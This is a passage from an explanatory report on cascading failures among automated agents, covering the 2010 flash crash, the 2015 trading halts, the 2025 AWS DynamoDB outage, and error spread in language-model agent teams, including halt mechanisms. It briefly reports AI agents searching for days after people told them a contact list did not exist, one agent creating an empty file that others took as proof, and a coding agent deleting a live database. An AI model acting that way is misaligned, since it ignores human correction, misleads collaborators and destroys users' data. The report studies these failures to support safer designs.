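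Operators could find that limit without blocking any streets by sending simulated requests from several hundred cars to the real reviewers, then adding cars until the answers came too late. In a second simulation, they could cut the connection to every car and count how many stopped in a live lane. The exercise should include calls from emergency dispatchers, since Waymo's cars and its telephone line had problems on the same evening.

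Since 1 July 2026, California has required operators to answer those calls from police and emergency officials within 30 seconds, according to Newser's *California Will Start Ticketing Driverless Cars*. The Presidio jam happened three days later, but nobody appears to have published how long Waymo took to answer that night.

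## Trading programs in 2010 and Amazon's cloud in 2025

Software agents can be tightly coupled even though they cannot physically block or hit one another, because what one program does often changes what another does next. On 6 May 2010, trading programs helped push US share prices down by more than 5% in under five minutes, and most of the fall reversed within half an hour. On 19 October 2025, two copies of one program at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, left a major database without a network address.

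### How one sale became a crash

The 2010 fall, known as the flash crash, began in a futures contract called the E-Mini. Its value follows the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, so investors use it to bet on the whole stock market or protect themselves against a fall. Two regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), investigated for almost five months. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reproduces an edited summary of their report.

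Investors were already nervous that day about Greek government debt. In the early afternoon, a mutual-fund company started a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, whatever the price, and it sold all 75,000 in about 20 minutes. In an earlier sale, the company had combined manual trading with programs that also took account of price and time, and selling the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours.

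Some of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade very fast and seldom hold a large position for long:

| Time on 6 May 2010 | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:32 | The fund company's program starts selling |
| 14:41 to 14:44 | Fast traders trade nearly 140,000 contracts and cut their own holdings by about 2,000. The price falls about 3% |
| 14:45:13 to 14:45:27 | Fast traders trade over 27,000 contracts, mostly with one another, and end up with only about 200 more. The price falls another 1.7% |
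| 14:45:28 | The exchange's software pauses E-Mini trading for five seconds |
| 14:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price steadies and then rises |
| About 14:51 | The program finishes selling |
| About 15:00 | Most shares are back near their earlier prices |

The 9% rule was based on the assumption that heavy trading meant the market could absorb more. But fast traders were passing the same contracts back and forth, which raised the volume without adding buyers who wanted to keep them. Suppose the program sells 100 contracts and each changes hands five times in the next minute. That adds 500 to the volume, so the program sells 45 more. If each contract changes hands 12 times, the program sells 108 more, and the loop sustains itself. The regulators found that the program sold faster as volume rose.

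Traders had little warning from the figures they normally watched. *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* (Berman, 2010), a speech by an SEC adviser, describes the number of offers within about 0.1% of the current price as stable for most of the afternoon. But when investigators later analysed the full record, they found that offers to buy had fallen from about 100,000 contracts in the morning to 15,000 at 2:40 pm, and to about 1,000 a few minutes later.

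### When every firm pauses by itself

Many firms' programs had a fallback state. If prices moved too far, the program stopped trading so that a person could check whether the data were wrong. This is sensible for one firm, but at about 2:45 pm many firms stopped together, and some shares had almost no buyers left. Unlike a stopped robot, which gets in the way of others, a stopped trading program removes offers to buy that sellers rely on.

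Some people had placed orders to sell at any price. These orders were matched with placeholder offers to buy, which firms post to satisfy a rule and never expect anyone to accept, and some shares sold for a cent. After the market closed, the exchanges cancelled over 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier. However, more than 98% of the shares traded were sold within 10% of their 2:40 pm price.

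Even shares in very large companies ran short of buyers. Shares in the household goods maker Procter & Gamble were down 23% in one minute and 36% in the next, then rose by more than 25% within five minutes. Firms told Berman's colleagues that they did not know what was happening and thought it wise to hold back. Berman compared their separate pauses to a stadium where half the crowd stands and half sits, so that many people cannot see the field.

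### The dispute over the cause

The official report did not name the seller, but many people blamed the fund company Waddell & Reed, which said it had not intentionally disrupted the markets. Duffy (2010), testifying to the Senate for the exchange's owner, put the day's trading at 5.7 million E-Mini contracts, so the seller's order for 75,000 was only about 1.3% of the total. The brokerage Themis Trading argued that the market should have been able to absorb the order, and blamed the fast traders' "hot potato" volume instead. Only 35,000 of the contracts sold while the price was falling, and 17,000 of those were sold through offers that waited for a buyer.

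The share of daily volume is a poor measure of the order's size, however, because daily volume counts a contract each time it changes hands. A better measure compares the order with purchases by investors who meant to keep what they bought. Between 2:32 and 2:45 pm, these investors bought about 50,000 contracts, while sellers of the same kind, including the fund company, sold more than 80,000. Without the program's 35,000, purchases and sales would have been roughly equal. This does not prove that the crash would have been avoided, since the falling price may have prompted some of the other sales, but the order was large compared with what these investors bought.

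In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010) examined the role of fast traders using records that identified every account. Slides with the same title count 16 such traders among the 15,422 that traded the contract that day. The researchers conclude that fast traders did not cause the crash but made it worse. When a price is about to move, these traders' programs tend to take the last 100 or so contracts on offer before slower traders can. On a calm day this makes the price change a few milliseconds sooner, but during a one-sided rush it makes the price move further, and the larger swings make the programs act faster still.

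The official report drew partly on the study's first version, so this finding is not independent support for it. All four researchers had also worked for the CFTC, as employees or contractors. They could not measure how much the fast traders' behaviour cost other firms, because the CFTC cut off academic access to the data.

Evidence from another market supports the same conclusion. In *Equity Market Structure in 2016 and for the Future*, SEC chair White (2016) cites an official study of a sudden price spike in US government bonds in October 2014. The study found that two kinds of short-term professional trader accounted for nearly all the excess of aggressive buying, and that they appeared to add to their bets as the price rose.

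In 2015 US authorities accused Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, of contributing to the 2010 crash. They charged him with placing large sell orders that he did not intend to complete, which can make a market look weaker than it is. Sarao pleaded guilty the next year, but the plea does not establish how much of the fall those orders caused.

### The five-second pause

During the pause in E-Mini trading, selling pressure eased and more buy offers arrived. The fund company's program was still running and sold its remaining 40,000 contracts mostly while prices were rising. So there were buyers, but they had needed time to respond. Kirilenko and colleagues recommend short pauses like this, followed by a coordinated reopening.

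The evidence that the pause worked comes from one event, and buyers might have returned at that price anyway. CME Group's *Statement on the Joint CFTC/SEC Report* (2010) urged regulators to require similar pauses in every market, and the company owns the exchange, so it had an interest in the pause being seen to work. Still, coincidence seems unlikely, because the price had been falling for several minutes and steadied almost as soon as trading resumed.

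The pause did not protect individual shares, which traded on other exchanges. Many reached their worst prices after the futures had begun to recover. Regulators therefore introduced automatic pauses for individual shares. Under the version that took effect in 2013, a share must trade within a band around its average price over the previous five minutes, usually 5% either way for large companies. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops everywhere for at least five minutes.

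### The halts of 24 August 2015

The new system had worked well when a single share was in trouble. Its first test in a market-wide fall came on 24 August 2015, when investors were worried about China's economy. *Strengthening U.S. equity market structure to better address extreme volatility*, a New York Stock Exchange report by Wilson, Pearson and colleagues (2016), counted 1,278 halts that day, compared with 39 on a typical day. According to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*, the SEC found that 1,058 of the halts were in 327 exchange-traded funds and similar products, while 80% of such products had none.

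An exchange-traded fund holds a set of shares and has its own share price. Trading firms normally keep that price close to the value of the holdings. If the fund becomes cheaper than its holdings, they buy the fund and sell the holdings, which pushes the prices together. To do this, they need to know what the holdings are worth and be able to trade them. That morning, many holdings had stopped trading or had not yet opened. Some firms withdrew, the funds' prices moved away from the value of their holdings, and more trading halts followed.

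Missing share prices cannot fully explain the mispricing, because a large fund that held only Nasdaq shares also traded well below its proper value, although all of those shares had opened on time. The SEC's *Cornerstone Analysis of Trading and Market Quality Metrics on August 24, 2015* (2017) compares three funds that track the S&P 500. Two stayed fairly close to the futures price. The third was halted twice, and between those halts the gap between its best buying and selling prices widened to more than 250 times its usual size. Since all three funds tracked the same index, something besides missing share prices must explain why the third behaved differently. The halts may have driven trading firms away from it, but they may also have happened because firms had already left.

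The bands hindered the recovery because they narrowed at 9:45 am. Before then they were twice as wide, so a fund could fall from $50 to $45 without a halt. Afterward they allowed a move of only 5%, but the fund had to rise by 11% to get back to $50, so a fast recovery could trigger two halts. One trading firm described this as "elevator down" and "stairs up". More than 60% of the day's halts stopped a price that was rising.

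Halts also ended too early. Trading could resume after five minutes even if sellers still far outnumbered buyers, and the price would then soon hit the edge of the band again. In 79 securities this happened at least five times. "What we need is not a time-based halt but a liquidity-based halt," one participant told the exchange, meaning a halt that lasts until there are enough buyers and sellers. Regulators later approved a change in this direction. According to the Federal Register's *Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness of the Fifteenth Amendment* (2017), a pause now continues until the share's main exchange has reopened it through its own procedure.

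A longer halt also has a drawback, because traders who use that share's price to value other assets must go without it for longer. The 2010 pause mostly avoided this problem because it lasted five seconds and stopped the contract that much of the market used as a guide to prices, while the 2015 halts removed hundreds of separate prices at different times.

The prospect of a halt can also drive trading firms away, even though halts are meant to bring them back. In 2015, some firms held back because they feared that a market-wide halt would leave them stuck with whatever they had just bought. Others feared that exchanges would cancel trades unpredictably. If a firm buys a share at $96.00 and sells it at $96.10, and the exchange cancels only the purchase after the price has risen to $103, the firm must buy another share at $103 to cover its sale. Its ten-cent profit becomes a loss of almost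 $7.

Trading was never halted across the whole market. A 7% fall in the S&P 500 would have triggered a halt, and by live prices its companies were down by as much as 8%. Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, citing the SEC's findings, reports that the official index fell only 5.2% because it used the previous trading day's closing price for every share that had not yet opened on its main exchange. The safeguard depended on data that the disruption had made out of date. It is unknown whether one coordinated halt would have worked better than the 1,278 separate ones.

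### Two updates in the wrong order

Out-of-date information also caused the AWS outage. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) traces it to a race condition, a flaw that appears only when separate processes act in a certain order.

DynamoDB is a database that AWS customers and many of AWS's own services use. To reach it, a program looks up its name in the internet's directory, the domain name system, and receives the numerical addresses of machines that can take the request. These machines change constantly, so AWS automated updates to the directory. A program called the Planner regularly writes a plan listing the machines each name should lead to. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, apply the plans. They run independently in separate locations so that updates continue if one fails.

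On the night of 19 October, two Enactors, here called A and B, interfered with each other in AWS's Northern Virginia region:

1. Enactor A picks up a plan, checks that it is newer than the last one applied, and starts updating names one by one. It is unusually slow and has to retry several of them.
2. The Planner meanwhile produces many newer plans.
3. Enactor B picks up one of the newest and quickly applies it to every name.
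4. B starts a clean-up that deletes plans much older than its own. At the same time, A reaches DynamoDB's main name in the region and replaces B's new plan with its old one.
5. B's clean-up deletes A's plan because it is so old. That plan is now in use, so DynamoDB's name no longer leads to any address.
6. The deletion leaves the records in an inconsistent state that stops every Enactor from applying later plans. Only a person can repair it.

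A's check was correct when A made it, but A checked only once, at the start. A robot could make the same mistake by looking into an empty crossing, stalling for a minute and then driving in without looking again. AWS's safeguard kept two Enactors from leaving a mixture of plans at one name, but it did not stop an old plan from replacing a newer one. A second check at the moment of writing could have prevented that. B's clean-up could also have confirmed that a plan was no longer in use before deleting it.

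Perrow warned that safeguards add parts that can interact, as the three Enactors did. With only one Enactor, there would have been no race, but its failure would have stopped all updates.

### Why recovery took longer than the fault

Engineers restored the addresses in just over two and a half hours. AWS's service for renting out virtual servers took more than 11 hours longer to return to normal:

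| Pacific time, 19–20 October 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 23:48 | DynamoDB's name stops leading to any address |
| 00:38 | Engineers identify the faulty record |
| 02:25 | They finish restoring the addresses, and a backlog overwhelms the system that manages physical servers |
| 04:14 | They limit new requests and start restarting parts of that system |
| 05:28 | The servers are available again, but a backlog of network settings builds up |
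| 09:36 | Engineers switch off the automatic removal of machines that fail health checks |
| 10:36 | Network settings reach new virtual servers at normal speed |
| 13:50 | Renting virtual servers works normally |

The management system holds a lease on each physical server, a temporary claim that it must renew every few minutes using DynamoDB. During the outage these leases gradually ran out. Virtual servers that were already running carried on, but AWS could not start new ones on a machine without a lease. When DynamoDB came back, the management system tried to renew the leases across the whole region, but there were so many that attempts timed out before it could complete them. Each failed attempt went back into the queue, creating a state AWS calls "congestive collapse".

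As an invented example, suppose 10,000 machines need a lease, the system can complete 50 leases a second, and an attempt expires after 100 seconds. If the system works on all 10,000 at once, they take 200 seconds, so every attempt expires and the work starts again. If it accepts at most 4,000 at a time, each batch takes at most 80 seconds, and all 10,000 machines have a lease after 200 seconds. Limiting the incoming work, known as throttling, lets the system finish a job it could otherwise never complete. Each answer from the reviewers in San Francisco cleared one request, but much of the work at Amazon went into attempts that failed.

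AWS had no established procedure for this kind of recovery. The engineers tried several other measures before they throttled the requests and restarted selected machines, which emptied their queues. Because of the throttling, many customers who asked for a new virtual server received an error message until early afternoon.

Clearing one backlog created another, and new virtual servers started before their network settings arrived. They therefore failed the automatic health checks that decide which machines receive traffic. The checks took working machines out of service, put them back when the next check succeeded, and then removed them again. This repeated switching overloaded the checking system, which began to withdraw capacity from entire locations. Engineers turned off the automatic withdrawal, which brought all the healthy machines back into use.

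Another fallback failed because it covered only one kind of fault. The AWS support website was designed to bypass a subsystem for account data if it did not respond. During the outage the subsystem responded, but with invalid data, and the website locked out legitimate users.

After the outage, AWS switched off the Planner and Enactors worldwide until it could fix the race condition. It is also adding a limit on how much capacity a failed health check can remove, so that a wrong result does less damage. AWS will base throttling in one of the overloaded systems on queue length, and will add tests that cover lease recovery as well as normal operation.

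### One owner or many

The two Enactors served the same company and had the same purpose, which shows that agents can undo one another's work without having opposed interests. AWS could therefore treat the problem as one of ordering. But a trading firm may profit from selling before its rivals do, and a firm that volunteers to slow down bears the cost alone. For this reason, Kirilenko and colleagues favour changing how the exchange works, with rules that apply to every firm at the same moment.

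Ownership also affected who could intervene. AWS engineers could restart, throttle or disable any part of the system. In 2010 the exchange could stop trading in its own contract, but nobody could order the firms that had withdrawn to return. Divided ownership also slowed the investigation. The CFTC assembled the E-Mini records in a few weeks because they came from one exchange, whereas the SEC needed three months to combine records from the many exchanges where shares trade.

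A single owner can also be a single point of failure. The empty record disrupted Amazon's own video and music streaming and took down the messaging service Signal for hours, according to heise online's *AWS Outage* (2025). Some customers had copies of their data in other AWS regions and could still use them.

The evidence on the flash crash comes from regulators, exchanges, trading firms and their critics, who had reasons to correct one another. Only AWS has given a detailed account of the race inside its systems. The company was unusually frank about its mistakes, but it did not explain why Enactor A was so slow that night.

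## How errors spread among language-model agents

Amazon's Enactors followed fixed rules, but many newer software agents run on large language models, which read and write ordinary text. When these agents work together, one agent's output becomes part of another's input. A mistake can then pass from agent to agent as a plausible sentence that nobody checks.

### How a team of agents works

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, describes an agent as a language model running in a loop. The model plans a step, the surrounding software carries it out with a tool such as a web search or a code editor, and the result returns to the model as new text. A team of agents consists of several of these loops connected together. Each agent's role is often just a paragraph of instructions, so a "researcher"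 and a "reviewer" may be the same model with different instructions. The agents exchange messages or share a memory, such as a folder of files or a chat history.

Most teams in the experiments below have one of four structures:

- In a chain, each agent passes its work to the next.
- In a star, a coordinator hands out tasks and collects the results.
- In a mesh, all the agents read one another's messages, as in a group chat.
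- In an independent team, the agents work separately and a final step combines their answers.

Suppose a researcher agent reads about a drug trial with 120 patients but records 1,200. An analyst agent uses that number to calculate how reliable the result is, and a writer agent calls the trial large. A reviewer agent then approves the report because it matches the analyst's figures. The other three agents worked correctly with the researcher's wrong number, and none of them opened the original trial report.

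### A chain of five agents

Whether errors build up depends on how often later agents correct them. Suppose five agents work in a chain. Each has a probability of 0.05 of introducing an error into correct work, and a probability *c* of correcting an error it inherits. If the work is wrong with probability *e* when an agent receives it, the probability that it is wrong afterwards is:

*e* × (1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*) × 0.05

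| After agent | Wrong if *c* = 0 | Wrong if *c* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 2 | 9.8% | 7.3% |
| 3 | 14.3% | 8.3% |
| 4 | 18.5% | 8.7% |
| 5 | 22.6% | 8.9% |

Without correction, the error rate keeps climbing and reaches 64% after 20 agents. If each agent corrects half the errors it inherits, the rate levels off at about 9%, still nearly twice the first agent's 5%. To hold the rate at 5%, each agent would have to correct 95% of inherited errors.

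A single agent doing all five steps would also accumulate errors, so the example does not show that teams are worse. The result depends heavily on *c*, and recent experiments suggest very different values for it.

### A planted error that almost every agent repeated

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, planted one false statement in six teams of three or four agents, each team built with a different popular software framework. They put the statement, a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved, in the first agent's instructions. In five teams, every agent ended up relying on the notice, and in the sixth an average of 89% did. Some teams included a reviewer, which did not reliably stop the error. In the teams that used group chats, the error reached every agent within three messages.

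These results imply a *c* close to zero, but the test made correction difficult. Developers train models to follow instructions, and a later agent would have needed outside evidence to reject the notice. When the researchers instead inserted a plainly worded false claim as an ordinary message, it rarely reached the final result in most settings, but in one setting it did in 47% of runs. How far an error spreads therefore depends partly on how much authority its source has.

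The researchers also built a mathematical model of the spread, similar to models of infectious disease. In each round, every upstream agent that has adopted the error has a probability β of passing it on. If β is 0.4, an agent that reads one such message adopts the error with probability 0.4, and an agent that reads two adopts it with probability 1 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.64. An agent that has already adopted the error drops it with probability δ. A new error tends to multiply if:

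β × ρ > δ

Here ρ is a number calculated from the map of which agents read whose messages. For five agents, ρ is 4 in a mesh and 2 in a star. In a one-way chain it is 0, because no message returns to an agent that has already passed it on. The formula therefore predicts that errors in a chain never multiply. This is true only in the sense that each agent passes the error to one other, and the error can still reach the end of the chain. In Xie and colleagues' five-agent chain, it reached 92% of the agents. The formula is a poor guide to the safety of a chain, and the researchers describe it as a heuristic, not a calibrated predictor of risk.

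The researchers estimated β and δ from 20 trials for each structure. The "error" in these trials was a random codeword, and the researchers counted how many agents repeated it. The estimates of δ were between 0 and 0.025, so agents hardly ever dropped the codeword. But a codeword is neither true nor false, so these trials are weak evidence of how often agents correct real mistakes.

Another experiment measured the effect of correcting a team late. When the correction came at step 2, the team had produced one round of work based on the error, compared with 3.9 rounds when it came at step 6. The measure counts the work that someone would have to redo, not how readily the agents accept the correction, so it is better evidence of a growing backlog than of the growing resistance to correction that the researchers describe.

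### Errors that shrank along a chain

Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, found the opposite trend. Their main experiment measured errors that the models made on their own, rather than planted ones. Three models, GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA-3-70B, answered questions on ten topics, from photosynthesis to the Roman Empire, in 250 chains of two agents and 250 chains of three. Each agent received the question and any earlier answers, then wrote its own answer.

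The researchers split every answer into single claims, compared these with reference facts, and used a language model as a second judge. They gave each answer a score from 0 (every claim supported) to 1 (no claim supported). In the three-agent chains, the average score fell from 0.422 after the first agent to 0.272 after the last. In the two-agent chains, it fell from 0.413 to 0.345.

Chain length was probably not the only cause of the improvement. GPT-5.3's average over the whole experiment, 0.418, exactly matches the average for first agents, and LLaMA's exactly matches the score for third agents. The models must therefore have worked in a fixed order, with GPT-5.3 first and LLaMA last, so the improvement may partly reflect the choice of the last model. A separate test of all six orders supports this. Chains ending with LLaMA scored 0.26 to 0.27, where lower is better, and those ending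 with GPT-5.3 scored 0.33 to 0.34. But GPT-5.3 did better in last place than in first, so reading earlier answers does seem to have helped.

The lower scores came with a slight drop in factual accuracy, which the researchers measured separately. It fell from 0.789 to 0.769 along the three-agent chains. They found one reason by tracking individual claims as answers passed from one agent to the next: 35% became correct, 19% became less wrong, 21% stayed wrong, 7% got worse, and 11% disappeared. An answer with fewer claims can contain fewer unsupported ones but also be less informative.

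If only full corrections count, *c* in this experiment was about 0.35. In the five-agent example, that would give a final error rate of about 12%.

### Predicting the damage from each agent's responses

Before deploying a team of agents, designers would like to know how far errors will spread through it. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, tested whether measurements of individual agents can predict this. They ran each question twice, once normally and once with a planted error, and measured how much each agent's input and output changed. They then estimated how strongly each agent passes on a change and combined these estimates along the team's message routes.

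In a simplified example, suppose a change of size 1 in agent A's input changes its output by 0.8, and agent B passes on half of what it receives from A. The predicted change in B's output is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. If the error can also reach B by another route, the model adds that route's contribution. The full model tracks four kinds of error at once, including factual mistakes and unsupported claims, because one kind can turn into another.

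The researchers tested six team structures with three sizes of the Qwen model, on questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. They compared the predicted and actual rankings of the test conditions from least to most affected by errors. The rank correlation averaged 0.84, where 1 means identical rankings. A simpler method, which predicted the final change from the planted change and ignored the agents in between, reached 0.47.

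The method predicted the size of the change only slightly better than the simpler method did, with an average error of 0.23 instead of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. It is therefore more useful for comparing designs than for estimating the damage. The measurements were made by a language model. The researchers checked such judges against other models, but they say this check does not validate the older measurements behind the 0.84 figure.

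Their simplest result may matter most to designers. Accuracy fell by an average of 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, when the planted error was in material that all the agents received, but by only about 2 to 4 points when one agent received it. An error in a shared document is a single fault that affects every agent, and it leaves none of them with a correct copy to compare it with. If only one agent has the wrong version, the others can still outvote or correct it.

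This also helps explain why the other two studies disagree. The models in Jamshidi and colleagues' chains had learned about photosynthesis and DNA in training, so a later agent could recognise an earlier one's mistake. The models did worse on harder topics such as black holes. Xie and colleagues' agents had no background knowledge of where a company keeps its data. Adding agents reduces errors when the new agents know something the earlier ones did not. Otherwise, it mostly creates more chances for an error to be repeated.

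### Whether a coordinator helps

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) ran the most controlled comparison of team structures in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They compared a single agent with independent, star, mesh and hybrid star-mesh teams. They tested 260 combinations of model, structure and task, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and gave every design the same tools, instructions and computing budget.

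The effect of using a team varied by task. On financial analysis, which agents can divide into separate parts, a star team scored 81% higher than a single agent. In a planning game where each step depends on the last, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse. Mesh teams had an advantage of about 9% in web search. Teams also tended to make results worse when a single agent succeeded more than 45% of the time. The case for teams may weaken as models improve, because single agents will pass that threshold on more tasks.

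Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times, while teams with a central coordinator amplified them 4.4 times because the coordinator checked work before passing it on. These figures describe errors in the record of the agents' steps rather than wrong final answers, which could become at most five times as frequent if a single agent were wrong 20% of the time. The comparison suggests that coordinators catch many of their workers' mistakes.

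Xie and colleagues also found that a coordinator limits the spread of its workers' errors but not of its own. In two star teams, they planted the same kind of error with either the coordinator or one worker. The coordinator's error spread to every agent in both teams, while a worker's error reached 9.7% of the agents in one team and 15.9% in the other.

A calculation based on a theorem in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) compares the errors a coordinator catches with those it adds. Suppose five workers each do a separate part of a job and each makes an error with probability 0.05. Without a check, the job contains an error 22.6% of the time. A coordinator that catches half of the errors reduces this to 11.9%. The theorem assumes that the coordinator makes no mistakes. If it instead introduces an error into 5% of jobs, the error rate is 16.3%, and if it does so in more than about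 12%, the team would be better off without it. The coordinator is therefore a good place to use the most reliable model and the most careful checks.

### Shared blind spots and the unchecked whole

Reid and colleagues' framework covers what happens when organisations connect their agents, first internally and then with those of other companies. They argue, among other things, that agents built on the same model share blind spots. A team may ask three agents the same question and take the majority answer. If each agent is wrong 10% of the time, the majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time when their errors are independent, but 10% of the time when they always make the same errors. In the second case, the two extra agents add cost without improving accuracy.

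Using different models gives only limited protection against shared errors. Reid and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 language models, which found that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If they had picked wrong answers at random on a question with four options, they would have agreed a third of the time.

Discussion among agents can spread errors further. Developers train models to be agreeable, and an agent that sees other agents agree tends to change its own answer to match. Each change makes the consensus look stronger to the next agent. The framework's suggested remedies are to hide the other answers until each agent has committed to its own, or to instruct one agent to disagree.

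Its other main argument is that often no agent checks the overall task. Each one verifies that it has done its own part, as in the drug-trial example, but nobody compares the final result with what the user wanted. In the framework's example, a contractor asks a company chatbot for a flight to a conference in Sydney. The chatbot passes on an accurate summary that leaves out the departure city. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive from head office and books business class from the wrong airport. A form with required fields would have exposed the gap, because the booking agent would have found the departure airport blank and asked. But a form cannot catch a plausible wrong answer, so someone still has to compare the result with the request.

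Both problems are harder to manage when the agents belong to different companies. Two companies may mean different things by a field called "deadline", and each can see only its own logs. They also may not realize that their agents run on the same model.

In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) distinguish three ways groups of agents can fail. Agents with the same goal may fail to coordinate, those with different goals may come into conflict, and those that ought to compete may collude. They warn that errors can pass through networks of agents and that agents built on similar models may fail together. Their central point is that testing each agent separately cannot establish that a group of them is safe. The later experiments support this for errors, since the same planted mistake did very different amounts of damage depending on which agent received it.

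### Four days spent looking for a list

The best-documented incident in Reid and colleagues' framework happened in AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies work together, each with its own computer, and share a chat. In mid-2025, four of the agents were organising an event when OpenAI's o3 referred to a nonexistent list of 93 contacts. o3 asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet to look up the list, and Sonnet created an empty file with the list's name in the shared folder. The other agents then took the file as proof that the list was real.

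The four agents searched for the list for four days, even though people repeatedly told them it did not exist. Each agent spent more than eight hours on the search before a person ended it. The team used models from different companies, so variety alone did not stop the error from spreading. A label on the file showing who created it and from what source might have stopped the spread.

This was an experiment with little at stake. Documented failures of commercial teams are hard to find, partly because companies seldom publish embarrassing failures they discover internally, and partly because few companies yet connect their agents deliberately. Businesses consulted for the framework in 2026 mostly used separate agents, or passed each task from one agent to the next in a fixed order. The public failures mentioned in the framework, such as a coding agent that deleted a live database, each involved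 only one agent. The shortage of reported incidents is therefore weak evidence that teams are safe.

### One strong agent, or an independent check

If messages between agents spread errors, a company could use one good agent instead of a team. A single agent keeps all its earlier work in view, whereas a team has to compress that work into messages and loses information each time. Teams also use more computing power, which makes many comparisons with single agents unfair. *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) cites research in which single agents matched teams when both could use the same total amount of computing power. Kim and colleagues' results on planning also favor single agents, but their results on financial analysis are a clear exception.

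In Jamshidi and colleagues' comparison, a single agent with access to outside documents was more accurate (0.815) than a single agent without them (0.792) or the three-agent chain (0.769). But the chain had the lowest score for unsupported claims, so the better choice depends on whether missing information or false information does more harm.

Using a single agent instead of a team does not remove every problem that teams have. The agent can repeat an early mistake through all its later steps, and if thousands of companies use the same model, their agents have the same blind spots even though they never exchange messages.

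The experiments support independent checking more strongly, provided the checker has its own evidence. Asking the same model to look again is a much weaker check. Reid and colleagues cite another study that used a planner, an executor and a critic. In that study, a flawed initial plan was the strongest predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors.

### Checking every message

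Xie and colleagues built a safeguard that sits between the agents and checks what they send. It works in four steps:

1. A small language model splits each message into single claims.
2. The safeguard compares each claim with a record of claims it has already confirmed. Somewhat like a robot fleet's dependency graph, the record shows which claims depend on which others.
3. It sends contradicted claims back to the agent that made them, with the evidence, and asks for a new version.
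4. It either labels unconfirmed claims as uncertain and passes them on, or checks them against a knowledge base first.

In the fast setting, the safeguard only labels unconfirmed claims. In the balanced setting, it also checks those from influential agents such as coordinators, and in the strict setting it checks them all. The researchers compared these settings with three alternatives: having each agent review its own message, filtering whole messages, and allowing messages to travel only along approved routes. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word, and the number of tokens is a common measure of computation.

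| Method | Results free of the planted claim | Results free of it and usable | Tokens per good result | Seconds per good result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-review | 32% | 32% | 12,749 | 92 |
| Whole-message filter | 79% | 11% | 19,902 | 99 |
| Approved routes only | 76% | 16% | 13,323 | 65 |
| Safeguard, fast | 89% | 88% | 21,227 | 150 |
| Safeguard, balanced | 93% | 91% | 30,844 | 180 |
| Safeguard, strict | 94% | 93% | 57,610 | 218 |

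When the message filter and the route check kept the false claim out of the result, it was mostly because they stopped the team from producing a usable one. The safeguard's fast setting kept nearly all of the work usable and used about two-thirds more tokens and time than self-review. The strict setting used almost three times as many tokens as the fast one and gained only five percentage points.

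These averages include deliberate attacks as well as plainly worded false claims. The gain against ordinary mistakes is probably smaller, because most teams rejected the plain claims without help. In the team most vulnerable to them, a plain claim reached the final result in about 21% of runs without the safeguard and 0% to 4% of runs with it. The safeguard also relied on a knowledge base the researchers built themselves. A company with incomplete or outdated reference data could expect worse results.

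Detecting errors barely helped unless the safeguard also blocked them. When the researchers turned off the blocking but kept the checks running, only 3% of results were free of the false claim, compared with 2% without any safeguard. The checks still used nearly five times as many tokens as an unprotected team.

Strengthening one agent takes less computation than checking every message. Yu and colleagues used their measurements to choose one agent in each team and gave it relevant documents. Accuracy rose by an average of 19 percentage points, and the teams used 16% more tokens. The researchers had not planted any errors in this test, so it shows that giving documents to a well-chosen agent improves a team's answers, not that it stops an error from spreading.

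In a separate test, the researchers disabled agents by replacing their normal instructions, then let the method choose one to repair. Accuracy recovered from 0.17 to 0.31, almost the healthy teams' 0.32. This is good evidence that the method can find a broken agent, but real errors are usually harder to locate than such a crude fault.

### Stopping a whole job

An operator can also stop all the agents at once. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, states that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. That is quick for a job that runs for hours, but Xie and colleagues' small unprotected teams finished an entire task in about 41 seconds on average. In such a team, an error could reach every agent before the halt took effect. The 35 seconds also exclude the time people take to notice an error and order the halt. In AI Village,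 people knew about the mistake long before anyone ended the search.

Halting a coordinator may not halt the agents it has started. Reid and colleagues recommend that a shutdown signal pass automatically from each agent to those below it, and that every agent have a time limit in case the signal fails. They also recommend saving checkpoints, because stopping a job leaves the false claims in its files and memory, and the error returns if the job restarts from those files.

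A central halt also works only within one organisation. If a supplier's agent sends a wrong price and a retailer's agent places an order based on it, the supplier can stop its own agent but not the retailer's. Neither company can cancel the order alone, and resolving a dispute over it through contracts and courts would be slow.
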